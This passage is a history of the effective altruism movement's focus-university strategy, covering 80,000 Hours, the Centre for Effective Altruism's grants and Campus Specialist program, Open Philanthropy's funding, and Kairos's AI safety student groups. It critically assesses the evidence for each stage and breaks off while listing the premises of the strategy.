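# The focus-university strategy in effective altruism and AI safety field-building: a history

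## What was the focus-university strategy, and which organizations ran it?

The focus-university strategy was a way to recruit students into effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with given time or money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that developed in Oxford, chose a short list of selective universities, paid people to run student groups there, and hoped the groups would lead members into careers that CEA and its funders rated highly. CEA ran the strategy in its fullest form in 2021 and 2022. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

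The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) called the universities on its list "focus universities". By June 2021 there were 17: thirteen in the United States, including Harvard, Stanford and MIT; Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics in Britain; and the University of Hong Kong. CEA chose them mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, to location in regions whose global influence was growing fast, and to how well the existing student group was doing. Groups at other universities could still get advice from CEA and money for books and events, but they now had to apply to a separate body, the EA Infrastructure Fund, for a paid organizer (the person, student or not, who runs a group).

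The strategy was unusual in paying organizers. Student societies mostly rely on volunteers, and Open Philanthropy (2024) noted that undergraduate groups in other fields rarely pay part-time organizers. Effective altruism groups also relied on volunteers until 2018, when CEA began its Community Building Grants, which paid people to organize in cities, countries and universities.

These careers followed from the movement's views about which problems matter most. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched the Campus Specialist program, which placed full-time CEA employees at focus universities, its examples were technical AI safety (research on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm), alternative meat research and biosecurity policy. It also counted global poverty among the pressing problems. Open Philanthropy's interest was somewhat narrower. Bergal and Zabel, two of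 its grantmakers, wrote in August 2022 that their student funding came from its longtermist budget. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and people who hold it tend to worry most about catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilization. Bergal and Zabel still funded groups with nearer-term concerns, but their stated aim was to get promising people to consider working on the long-term future. Funders call this kind of work field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a field rather than doing its research.

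The strategy is harder to date than any single program because the short list of universities, the paid organizers and the push toward certain careers did not always go together. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid organizers for about three years before it narrowed its university grants to the list of 17. From mid-2022, Open Philanthropy paid organizers at any university. In 2024, CEA again singled out a few selective universities, this time ten, for extra help in the form of earlier mentoring, a planning retreat and a workshop, according to its *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program*.

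### What a student group does

At the start of term, a university effective altruism group advertises an introductory "fellowship", a discussion course in which a handful of students read set texts and meet to talk about them, usually with an older student leading. Organizers then invite the keenest participants to one-to-one conversations about what they care about and what they might do after graduating. Those who stay involved may go on a weekend retreat, and the group helps some of them attend an effective altruism conference, where they meet people who already work on the problems they have been reading about.

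A weekend retreat for students in the north-eastern United States cost under $200 a person, according to *14 high impact projects for ambitious students*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Students could spend more time on the ideas that weekend than they might in a whole semester of weekly meetings. The retreat had not taken place the year before, and the post attributes its return to one dedicated organizer. This helps explain why funders thought so much about who was organizing and how many hours they had.

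In 2024, CEA set numerical goals for the groups at its ten pilot universities. By the 2026–27 academic year, each group was to have at least 50 students a year finishing the introductory course and 15 to 20 members going to conferences. At least eight people a year, or about one for every six who finished the course, were to become newly "highly engaged". CEA's campus staff had earlier used that phrase for someone who understands the movement's principles, reasons well and takes significant action based on those principles, such as changing a career plan.

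Bergal and Zabel wrote that organizers, often very young, had to mentor and manage their peers, run large events, handle awkward personal situations, and learn difficult subjects well enough to lead discussions among very bright students. They usually did this alongside a degree and without a full-time manager. These demands were part of Open Philanthropy's case for paying organizers, and for paying them fairly well.

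An AI safety group works similarly but with a different syllabus, and its members don't need to accept effective altruism or even have heard of it. Zabel argued in 2022 that many people already think human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing, and that asking them to absorb a moral philosophy first might turn some of them away. Such groups were rare then, and she and Bergal gave the Harvard AI Safety Team as their example of the new efforts they wanted to see.

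### Who ran it, and who paid

Four organizations matter most. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, is named for the approximate number of hours in a working life. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started it in early 2011. It contributed mainly by popularizing the idea that a student's choice of career may be their largest chance to do good. Without that idea, there would be little point in student groups that aim mainly to change students' careers. 80,000 Hours also gave practical help. In 2022, for instance, Campus Specialists had guaranteed access to its advisers.

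CEA began later the same year as a legal umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, a community of people who give a substantial part of their income to effective charities. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the term "effective altruism" came out of the search for a name for the umbrella. CEA has run the EA Global conferences since 2015, and it also runs the Effective Altruism Forum and supports local and student groups. It launched EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that includes the EA Infrastructure Fund, and spun it off under independent leadership in 2020. So when CEA asked the Infrastructure Fund in 2021 to consider organizers outside the focus list, it was asking a former part of CEA that now made its own decisions.

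Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its press release about the change put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025). Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* page records about $6.8 million for student groups from 2022 to 2024, less than 0.2% of that total, although this figure leaves out money that reached campuses through grants to other organizations.

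By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had given 80,000 Hours over $9.8 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry, and in 2024 it described CEA as having been its grantee "for many years". So before Open Philanthropy paid student organizers through a program of its own, it was already funding both the organization that argued for career change and the one that took that argument to campuses.

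Kairos, the youngest of the four, supports students and other newcomers who want to work on AI safety. Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced it that October in *Introducing Kairos*, with two programs. The Fieldbuilder Support Program gave a semester of mentoring to organizers of AI safety student groups, and SPAR paired people early in their careers with experienced researchers for three-month projects. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy made Kairos responsible for funding most AI safety student groups, saying that organizers had benefited from more active support than it was in a position to provide. Kairos then combined the funding and mentoring into one program, the Pathfinder Fellowship. A year later, Kairos (2026) reported $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and a staff that had grown from three in January to twelve.

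Since the summer of 2025, the work has been split fairly clearly between two organizations. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page directs effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and AI safety groups to Kairos, and keeps a general application form for organizations with full-time staff who work with students. Coefficient Giving also provides much of the money for both channels. Several of the handovers in this history changed who read the applications and answered the emails, but not where the money came from. CEA made a similar point when it closed its focus-university program in 2022, calling the closure "a tactical shift about where funding for EA community building is coming from".

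Some smaller organizations worked on the same campuses. CEA named several that had helped focus-university organizers, including the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, and Lightcone, which hosted a winter retreat. The strongest student groups, at Cambridge and Stanford, had begun to offer programs to organizers elsewhere.

### The order of events

The table gives the main dates. Its last column names whoever supplied the information.

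| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours begins, and CEA forms as an umbrella organization for it and Giving What We Can | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2018 | CEA awards its first Community Building Grants | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| By June 2021 | CEA narrows its university grants to 17 focus universities | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Autumn 2021 | CEA launches the Campus Specialist program | Centre for Effective Altruism |
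| Mid-2022 | CEA ends its focus-university program; Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship replaces its funding | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | FTX fails, after CEA's program has already ended | Public record |
| July 2024 | CEA begins extra support for groups at ten pilot universities | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| October 2024 | Kairos announces itself as a new AI safety organization | Covarrubias and Topaz |
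| End of 2024 | Open Philanthropy passes effective altruism groups back to CEA and closes its stipends to new undergraduate applicants | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy closes its student-group program; Kairos takes on AI safety groups through Pathfinder | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Kairos reports $50 million from Coefficient Giving | Kairos |

CEA ended its focus-university program at least three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the collapse cannot have caused that decision. CEA's explanation for closing the program draws on a survey from January 2022 and on its update for the first quarter of that year, so the decision became public no earlier than the spring. By the first week of August, Bergal and Zabel were taking questions about Open Philanthropy's new fellowships and referring to "CEA's previous program". FTX's founder,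 Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the movement's largest donors, and the collapse did the movement great damage. It may well help to explain what happened to student groups afterwards.

Except for the FTX entry, every entry in the table relies on a participating organization's own account, as does most of the evidence about the strategy as a whole. The organizations also had close ties to one another. Zabel, whose employer funded CEA, enthusiastically endorsed the Campus Specialist program for its launch. She and Bergal later commented on a draft of CEA's explanation for passing the funding of student organizers to Open Philanthropy. When Kairos announced its $50 million, it thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its plans.

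The dates, lists of universities and grant sizes in these accounts are fairly reliable, since an error would be easy to spot and two organizations often describe the same handover. Claims about results are much harder to check. CEA thought it was "counterfactually responsible" for at least ten new part-time organizers at top universities, meaning that they would not have become organizers without its work, but it didn't publish the calculation behind that figure. Bergal and Zabel said they placed a very high value on the careers that student groups had influenced, but they kept their internal cost-effectiveness estimates private, partly because the estimates contained sensitive judgements about particular kinds of work.

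CEA published a survey in which full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated its help below the help they got from others, though it doubted whether the comparison was fair. The result probably deserves more trust because CEA published it despite being rated lower.

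## Why did effective altruism's career work start at a few elite universities?

Effective altruism's career work started at Oxford because its founders were studying and working there. Their arguments for concentrating on top students came later, mostly between 2014 and 2016, and rested partly on the fact that they already had this audience.

Benjamin Todd entered Balliol College, Oxford, in 2008, according to *You have 80,000 hours in your career*, the university's notice for an alumni lecture. He cared mainly about climate change at the time. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, he recalled hearing Toby Ord, the philosopher behind Giving What We Can, speak at one of the college chaplain's weekly talks. Ord argued that the best charities might do a thousand times as much good per pound as others. About a week later, Todd signed the pledge to give away 10% of his income.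 He and others in Ord's circle then reasoned that if charities differ that much, careers probably do too, since anyone could at least choose to work for a better charity.

In February 2011 Todd and William MacAskill gave a lecture on which careers do the most good. MacAskill argued for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and Todd covered research, government and advocacy. Todd remembers 20 to 25 people attending, of whom perhaps six completely changed their careers. One of them, Richard Batty, told MacAskill he should start an organization. Batty, MacAskill and two others set up High Impact Careers over the following months, while Todd was mostly busy with other things. Todd returned late in the summer to run it, recruited at the Oxford freshers' fair, and helped choose the name 80,000 Hours that autumn.

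Six people out of 25 is a remarkable result for one lecture, and it probably explains some of the founders' later confidence in talking to students. But the figure comes from a founder's recollection eleven years later, and the audience may well have included people who already sympathized with Giving What We Can.

MacAskill then gave the lecture at many other universities. The founders also sought press coverage, which Todd later considered a mistake. It left 80,000 Hours with a reputation for promoting banking careers, and he thought it brought in few people who were serious about changing their plans. The founders could have given the university talks without press coverage. Volunteers did all of this work until July 2012, when CEA's first five employees, including Todd, started work. According to 80,000 Hours, their first office was a balcony above an Oxford college dining hall.

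### Choosing talented graduates

80,000 Hours estimated the size of its target audience in *Our strategic review May 2014*. About 1.8 million students graduate in the United States each year, and it estimated that at least 30% of them were highly concerned with making a difference. It wanted to reach the most high-achieving and analytical tenth of that group, or about 50,000 new graduates a year. It planned to start with a smaller audience of people already active in effective altruism, who could help it build credibility, a team and a donor base.

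The 2014 definition didn't mention universities, so a brilliant student at an obscure college would have counted. By 2016 the organization was describing its initial audience as altruistic graduates at top universities, which made selective admission a stand-in for talent. This was convenient because students can be reached through freshers' fairs and student societies, but it left out most of the people the 2014 definition would have included.

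Staff at 80,000 Hours defended the narrow audience with common startup advice to win over a small market before trying a large one. They had already had the most success with talented graduates in their twenties. They conceded that this focus made effective altruism look more elitist, and saw no easy way to avoid that. The startup accelerator Y Combinator admitted 80,000 Hours in 2015 and introduced it on its site in *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter* (Ohanian, 2015).

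In its annual review the following year, 80,000 Hours (2016) gave five reasons for focusing on graduates in their twenties. Its staff understood this group best and had more credibility with them than with older people. Graduates also had the most demand for advice, were easy to reach through outreach at top universities, and were about to make career decisions. 80,000 Hours also argued that talented people are best placed to solve global problems, so focusing on them would let a small audience have a large effect. It cited research by Jonathan Wai finding that about 40% of the American elite, including senators and billionaires, had attended one of ten top universities.

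The first two reasons have more to do with the staff than with the students. People in their twenties who had recently left Oxford would understand other recent graduates and would struggle to advise a 45-year-old. The staff claimed to have done best with this audience, but they had also spent most of their time on it. Still, the ideas could persuade people the staff had never met. Of the 107 people 80,000 Hours had found by early 2014 who had changed their career plans because of its work, over 30 attributed the change to its online material alone. This doesn't tell us how a comparable effort at less selective universities would have gone, and the organization doesn't seem to have tried one.

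Open Philanthropy can't have chosen 80,000 Hours' audience, because it made its first grant to the organization in 2017, when that audience had been much the same for at least three years. The audience later widened, and 80,000 Hours (2019) gave its age range as 20 to 35. In 2025 the organization turned its attention to AI.

### Could £60,000 a year reach most of them?

80,000 Hours asked donors in December 2016 for at least £1.7 million, about four times what it had raised in its previous round. It argued in its fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it could more than triple in size just by focusing on altruistic graduates at top universities, and that paid marketing could reach most of them for about £60,000 a year.

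80,000 Hours started its calculation with the roughly 200,000 undergraduates at the world's top 20 universities. A quarter of them, or 50,000, choose a career each year, and it assumed that 30% of those cared about their social impact. Signing up these 15,000 students to the newsletter through Facebook adverts, at £4 each, would cost £60,000.

The 30% came from graduate surveys. 80,000 Hours admitted that many of these were by groups with an interest in a high figure, but thought the share among talented students was probably higher. The £4 is a bigger problem, because it holds only if all 15,000 subscribe and the last costs no more to recruit than the first. Subscribing to a newsletter is also a much smaller step than taking up a career.

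80,000 Hours tested the idea within a year. It spent $11,000 on Facebook adverts aimed at students and alumni of top universities who were in their twenties, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). Six months later it had about 3,500 new subscribers at an average of $3 each, but the price was rising, and each additional subscriber cost about $5. That was then about £4, which matched the expected price, at least for a list less than a quarter of the expected size.

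Within six months, the 3,500 subscribers had produced only 13 applications for coaching and three changes of career plan, which staff scored as 1 on a scale where the most valuable changes scored 10 or more. Staff flagged another eight people as potential 10s. Six months was a short time to judge by, since a major change took about two years on average. Even so, 80,000 Hours estimated that only 0.1% to 2% of the subscribers would make a plan change within two years, after weighting the changes by importance. At that rate, 15,000 subscribers would yield 15 to 300 changes. 80,000 Hours had recorded about 900 in the first eleven months of 2016, and had told donors that reaching most of these students should at least triple that number.

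So £60,000 might have bought most of the intended attention, but far less growth than the fundraising post suggested. 80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion and decided not to expand the adverts.

Another objection came from a commenter on the fundraising post, who thought the evidence for 80,000 Hours was very weak. The organization counted it as a success when someone moved from earning to give into direct work, and also when someone moved the other way. Both could be improvements only if each person was moving toward what they were comparatively good at, which is much harder to show. Todd replied that most of the changes involved people leaving ordinary careers, and that donors who insisted on strong evidence would never fund work on shortages of talent. He had a point about the funding, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any program of this kind, and the advertising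 test had resolved a fair amount of uncertainty for $11,000.

### Student groups before 2018

Volunteers ran the early student groups, and 80,000 Hours helped them with speakers and advice. The Cambridge group, which used the 80,000 Hours name, had an especially good first year. It held ten events with a total attendance of 680, and 80,000 Hours' *Review of progress July 2013 to April 2014* (2014) credits it with about ten significant changes of career plan and two Giving What We Can pledges. The Oxford group led to fewer plan changes. MacAskill also toured the east coast of the United States in this period.

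Harvard had an effective altruism society by 2014. One of its members had expected to go to medical school, but by 2016 she was preparing for a career in AI safety. She gave 80,000 Hours much of the credit, though she first encountered the ideas at an event run by the Harvard group. A Yale student described the group there as "really small" and stayed involved because of a dinner conversation with a visiting 80,000 Hours staff member. 80,000 Hours published both stories as examples of its highest-rated successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical member. In both cases, it is hard to separate the group's effect from that of the people who came to speak to it.

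80,000 Hours had 12 "target universities" by 2016, about five years before CEA's list of 17. That autumn it signed up 10,000 of their students to its newsletter, mainly at freshers' fairs. Over the year it gave 48 career workshops, each about four hours long, to more than 2,000 people, mostly at universities in the global top 20. It counted a plan change for about one participant in ten. Todd's team thought ten full-time staff could put most of the interested students at the top 20 universities through a workshop for about £800,000 a year.

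80,000 Hours had considered stationing people on campuses before. The 2014 review suggested training a career coach for every major university to build a local community there. 80,000 Hours' *Plans for the coming year May 2015* (2015) considered hiring ten coaches, based at first at top universities, but rejected the idea because online articles would grow faster and cost less per plan change. 80,000 Hours also stopped its workshops in February 2017, after staff found that an hour spent advising one carefully chosen person achieved more than an hour of workshop.

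80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have paid any student organizers. Its 2014 review describes group organizers as volunteers, and its draft 2017 budget sets aside £15,040 for workshop expenses and student groups combined, about a quarter of what it estimated a single entry-level employee cost. Yet it valued the work. Of the 32 plan changes it rated most highly in 2015 and 2016, three were by people who had gone on to run a student group. It left community building to CEA, which was already putting major support into that work.

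By the end of 2017, CEA was giving more attention to larger, established groups because they seemed best at winning people over. It was also working with local groups to send more members to 80,000 Hours for coaching (CEA 2017). The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN) gave groups advice and materials, including growth guides from the Secular Student Alliance, an American network of non-religious student groups. Richenda, who answered questions for LEAN on the Forum, called universities especially good places to start a group because students have free time, are looking for new ideas, and can get help from their institution or student union. These reasons apply as much to a large state university as to Harvard, so they make a stronger case for student groups in general than for putting them at elite universities.

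### How the Stanford group lapsed

Stanford had a strong group in 2015, and several of its members became well known within the movement. In 2016 the group became mostly inactive as people graduated and moved away, and for a few years it had only one active member. It still ran some events, but nobody made it a priority, and nobody new became deeply involved. CEA used this example in 2021 to argue for full-time staff, at the end of the post that launched its Campus Specialist program. CEA guessed that the movement had lost several people as good as the 2015 members.

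Todd's team at 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's main organizations, finished moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2017, but the nearby Stanford group stayed dormant. By then, 80,000 Hours was busy with online articles and individual coaching. This supports CEA's view that a group needs someone whose job is to keep it going.

The case for making that a full-time salaried job is weaker. Volunteers had built the 2015 group, since CEA didn't begin its grants to pay organizers until 2018. The Cambridge volunteers had handed over to a committee that 80,000 Hours considered strong. A planned handover, as at Cambridge, or a part-time stipend for one student might have been enough at Stanford, but CEA didn't compare these options with the full-time post it was advertising. Its estimate of the loss is also uncertain, as CEA partly acknowledged in a footnote saying the missing recruits were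 probably doing worthwhile things anyway. By 2021 Stanford had a thriving group again, but CEA didn't explain how that had happened, which would have been useful to know before hiring people to do the same elsewhere.

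## How did paid organizing begin with the Community Building Grants of 2018?

Paid organizing began as an open competition in February 2018, when CEA invited individuals and groups to apply for grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for local organizing. Most of the first grants went to city and national groups. Oxford and Cambridge were the only clear university groups among the first 18 to receive money for organizers. The phrase "focus university" doesn't seem to have come into public use until December 2020.

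### Why CEA decided to pay people

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had considered similar plans before and decided against them, according to its *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018). The movement had been small, so many local groups would have struggled to attract enough regular members. The best organizers also tended to have other valuable things to do, and CEA didn't know enough about the value of groups to ask them to give those up. CEA also worried that paying an average organizer might keep out a better one later, because people rarely start a rival group where a stable one exists.

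By 2018 the movement was larger, some of the groups had impressed CEA, and money from donors was more plentiful than skilled people. CEA thought grants might "turn money into talent". It addressed the question of organizers' time by calling the program an experiment, meant partly to find out whether they should keep organizing full time. It said much less about the risk of entrenching organizers chosen too early, though it expected the quality of potential organizers to rise as the movement grew, which made that risk worse.

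CEA also thought that a few of the larger, established groups produced far more value than the average one, and it wanted to improve some of the most promising groups instead of giving a little help to many. The strategy therefore concentrated support from the beginning, but in 2018 CEA looked for promising groups anywhere, and its stated criteria did not include university rankings.

### The first round

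By default, a full-time organizer would receive $35,000 to live on for a year, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. CEA would usually pay quarterly and ask for a short report each quarter with a list of spending. It would not employ the organizer, and it could stop the payments if the organizer didn't follow the agreed terms.

Applicants had until 21 March to send a CV, a description of their group and a proposal. Harri Besceli, who led the program, interviewed those who passed the first stage in April and May, and CEA asked for references in borderline cases. CEA gave each application three equally weighted scores, for the applicant's ability and skills, their understanding of effective altruism and organizing, and the group's potential. The total guided the final decision but did not determine it. Because two of the three scores assessed the applicant, a strong organizer in an unremarkable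 place had a reasonable chance.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported in October that it had made its decisions by June, offering 22 grants worth $623,000 in total. Eighteen paid people to work on their groups, and four covered general expenses or particular projects. CEA had expected to spend much less. It explained that the applicants were better than it had anticipated and that it now saw less risk of indirect harm from the grants.

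Of the 18 staffing grants, eight went to national groups and eight to city groups. Some of the cities, such as Freiburg and Madison, have large universities, so their groups may well have included students. The balance shifted toward universities over the next two years.

| Grants for organizers | University groups | City, national and other groups |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2018 | Oxford, Cambridge | Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden; Berlin, Freiburg, Geneva, London, Madison, Melbourne, Montreal, Toronto |
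| New grants, winter and spring 2019 | Yale, Stanford | Berlin, Zurich, a German scholarship project |
| Renewals during 2019 | Oxford, Cambridge | Czech Republic, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Geneva, Toronto |
| New grants that CEA named for 2020 | Brown, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Yale | New York |

Fourteen of the first 18 were in Europe. CEA later accepted that its networks, which were strongest in Britain, had probably influenced who applied. Several readers of the October announcement were surprised to see no organizer in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the movement's largest centres. Sarah Spikes, who managed a community space in Berkeley, replied that CEA had turned her down at first for lack of data. That December, it gave her $14,000 toward the rent. Another commenter found the gap less surprising, because organizations in the Bay Area already did much of what a paid organizer does elsewhere.

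### What counted as success

CEA judged the groups mainly by their members' careers. At the end of the first year, it would count the members who had reached at least the interview stage for internships or graduate programs in priority areas. In later years, it would count those who went on to work in these areas. Few students could have achieved much more than an interview in a year, and an interview at least meant that someone outside the group had taken the application seriously.

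CEA decided which jobs and areas counted by somewhat broadening 80,000 Hours' list of priority paths, the careers 80,000 Hours rated most highly. 80,000 Hours' opinions about careers therefore now helped determine which organizers kept their funding. CEA began with a restricted list because it thought adding roles later would be easier than removing them.

CEA saw that organizers might push members to apply for jobs that didn't suit them, or stop helping other groups because they would get no credit for it. Organizers might also become too sure that the approved careers were the right ones, since their income depended on it. CEA promised to consider other achievements case by case, and it required organizers to represent the movement well to receive further funding.

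It didn't mention the more basic problem that the measure couldn't separate what a group caused from what its members would have done anyway. Oxford students are good at getting interviews, so a group there could score well without changing anyone's mind, while a group at a less selective university might change several people's plans but have fewer interviews to report.

The sharpest objection in the comments was about which careers counted. The commenter read the 80,000 Hours list as covering work on risks to humanity's survival, jobs at effective altruism organizations, and earning to give. On that reading, work on global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would not count, and CEA would in effect be paying groups to produce careers aimed at the far future. He thought this could eventually split the movement. He also cited the latest survey of the movement's members,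 in which 54% had named one of those four areas as the top cause, and argued that CEA's measure was therefore itself a poor representative of effective altruism.

CEA replied in the thread that the list was already broader than he supposed. The first version had included any organization funded by Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, but CEA had since decided that this was too broad because Open Philanthropy funded so many kinds of work. CEA said it now planned to count anyone working at an organization on the 80,000 Hours job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organizations, and to consider other careers individually.

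This answered much of the complaint about poverty and animals. It did less for mental health and climate change, which CEA didn't mention, and it left 80,000 Hours in charge of the list. CEA defended that choice by saying 80,000 Hours had done the best research on high-impact careers. The survey doesn't refute this, because a majority of members can be wrong about which careers do the most good. The commenter's complaint that CEA should have flagged the issue more clearly seems fair, though CEA had given applicants some warning by describing its mission in the launch post as improving "humanity's long-term trajectory".

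CEA later moved some way toward his position. In its plans for 2021, it said it didn't feel well placed to rank individuals or career options. It would look for significant actions, such as changing career plans or pledging to give away 10% of one's income, and be "relatively agnostic" about which ones, so long as the person understood the ideas well.

By then the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had also stopped reporting results as a count of interviews. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* instead describes a survey of 145 members of groups that had received ten major grants in 2019. CEA judged that 86 of these members had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It rated how much difference the group had made in each case, classing 64 cases as weak, 19 as moderate and three as strong. One of the strong cases was a technical researcher who had attended more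 than 20 of the group's events in a year and traced their involvement to a group retreat.

This question was better than the one CEA had asked in 2018 because it at least tried to estimate the group's influence. But the answers were still members' own accounts, graded by CEA, which had funded the groups, and fewer people filled in the survey than CEA had hoped. Three strong cases from ten grants would be a good return only if each led to an exceptional career, and it was much too early to know whether they would.

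### Money, renewals and a higher bar

When CEA reported on the first round in October 2018, it described what the movement might look like within a few years if the program worked. The equivalent of 50 people would be organizing locally full time. Most of about 15 major universities and cities in Europe and North America would have full-time organizers, and five national or regional organizations would have a handful of staff each. Another five people would support all these grantees. More than 100 people a year would go into high-priority jobs from groups with a full-time coordinator. CEA called this one possible vision and warned that predictions were difficult at such an early stage. It listed universities and cities together, without giving universities priority.

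The program grew more slowly than this. CEA held a smaller round in early 2019, and by summer it was putting much of its effort into fundraising for the program. Glass (2019), in *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*, described a groups team of three, which she headed. She wrote that LEAN and the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had both supported groups directly, had moved on to other priorities. This left CEA with less help as its own commitments grew. Administration was evidently under strain too. *CEA update, June 2019* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2019) lists plans to move the paperwork to CEA's operations team, hire a contractor to help, and leave more time for contingencies in the grant schedule.

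In October 2019 CEA renewed several of the first grants, including Oxford's and Cambridge's. It also replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications and asked new applicants to start with a short expression of interest, so that staff could comment on their plans early. It raised its standard for new grants and expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new money before the end of the year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) explained that CEA was looking for a new chief executive, that its last fundraising round for the grants had brought in slightly less than it expected, and that it wanted reserves so that it could always afford renewals. Staff also needed time to write policies and support existing organizers.

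The strategic reason was that some grants had achieved much more than others. When a commenter asked how CEA knew this, Besceli replied that he had assessed each group against the program's criteria but had not yet explicitly compared the groups. The commenter also thought it was early to narrow the program, since CEA would learn more by trying many things in many places. Besceli agreed that exploration mattered, but thought that making fewer grants would free staff to try other ways of supporting organizers. He may have been right about the staff, but a year of results from groups that CEA hadn't compared was weak evidence about which kinds of grant worked best. Raising the bar only for newcomers also increased the risk of entrenchment, which CEA had worried about in 2018.

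Open Philanthropy was already paying for a good part of this. A committee set its September 2019 award to CEA at $1,755,921, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much was for organizers. It also provided about two-thirds of CEA's income, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*, so some of its money probably reached organizers through CEA's general budget too. Zabel, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, joined the board of CEA's British charity that year.

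CEA made 30 grants totaling $874,962 in 2019. The program cost $1.32 million in 2020, when it paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time organizers in 20 groups. That was two-fifths of the number in the 2018 vision.

### How CEA settled on "focus universities"

At the end of August 2020, CEA stopped taking new applications, apart from urgent ones, so that it could improve its assessments. It expected to reopen in January 2021 but did not. It had also begun choosing locations first and then looking for organizers. By advertising in New York and Cambridge, it found three full-time organizers whom it thought the program would probably have missed otherwise.

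CEA defended this approach by arguing that a grant makes more difference when the funder seeks out the organizer than when someone already keen to do the work applies. This seems right, but it also meant that CEA had to decide which places were worth searching. In *CEA's plans for 2021*, it admitted that it understood what made a grant valuable at a university better than it did for a city or a country, and it made student groups the center of its recruitment.

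CEA used the phrase "focus university groups" in both the 2020 review and these plans, which it published together on 10 December 2020. CEA told a reader who asked about the term that it covered 19 university groups, which at that point got additional calls with staff and took part in pilot programs. CEA was also trying out a new introductory course with six of the groups, involving about 200 students at universities such as Yale and MIT.

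CEA had some encouraging evidence for this choice. Attendance at events run by its focus university groups grew from about 2,000 people in 2019 to about 2,500 in 2020, while attendance across all groups fell from about 14,500 to 12,300, probably because of the pandemic. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the focus groups got more help and CEA's later selection criteria gave some credit to groups that were already doing well.

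The best example was the recovery of the Stanford group, part of which CEA described in its 2020 review. Two years earlier, the group had a small committee, and one of its main activities was a book discussion. Kuhan Jeyapragasan then became a full-time organizer on a CEA grant. By late 2020 the committee had 13 people, the group had separate programs on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and 195 people had taken the introductory courses that year, including some from other groups. CEA gave Jeyapragasan much of the credit, but also noted that several committed graduate students had arrived and that a Stanford research initiative on existential risk had started at about the same time as his grant.

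Emma Abele, who organized the group at Brown, reported that it went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year of CEA funding her work. Both cases suggest that a capable person with enough time can transform a student group quickly. They provide less evidence about whether the university has to be selective, since CEA's examples came from Stanford and Brown, both selective universities.

In spring 2021 Besceli wrote on the Forum that CEA was considering taking new applications from only some groups. By June CEA had limited its university grants to the focus list, which now had 17 universities.

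### Short grants and thin support

In a 2021 job advertisement for a manager of the grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admitted that more than half of its priority locations still had no full-time organizer. It said current organizers would be happier and more effective with more advice and support. Part of the manager's job would be to make organizing "a more appealing career path", for instance by clarifying what an organizer had to achieve for CEA to renew a grant.

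Half of the first 18 grants lasted a year, and the rest lasted three or six months. In 2018 CEA had talked of longer grants for especially successful groups, but none of the renewals it announced the following October ran for more than 12 months. A new graduate who took a grant gave up the start of another career for a post with no employer, at most a year of funding, and unclear conditions for renewal. CEA came to see this as a problem, and one reason it gave donors for building larger reserves at the end of 2020 was that it wanted to promise organizers several years of funding.

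The thin support was partly deliberate. CEA had said at the launch that it would be fairly hands-off and would choose people whose judgement it trusted. The first organizers got regular calls, a private online chat and one retreat. Some expected more. CEA acknowledged in its 2020 review that it hadn't made clear what it could offer, which may have kept them from looking for help elsewhere. It also thought it should have done more in a couple of cases where organizers complained. That year, one person worked on the grants full-time and a manager spent half their time on them. CEA also added online guides and fortnightly calls between new organizers and an experienced one.

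In autumn 2021, CEA replaced the grants for its focus universities with the Campus Specialist program. City and national groups continued to receive grants after 2021, and in 2026 CEA began handing over the evaluation of these grants to EA Funds.

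## What was the argument for concentrating on a short list of universities?

The argument was that unusually able people gather at a few universities while they are still deciding what to do with their lives, and that a good organizer there can redirect several of them a year. CEA made this case most fully in the autumn 2021 post that launched the Campus Specialist program. Its best evidence came from Open Philanthropy, which had surveyed 217 people whose careers it expected to do a great deal of good.

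The case has four premises:

- Gifted people, including many who will become influential, cluster at a small number of universities.
- Students are unusually open to new values and new career plans.
- A few people account for much of the good that a movement does.
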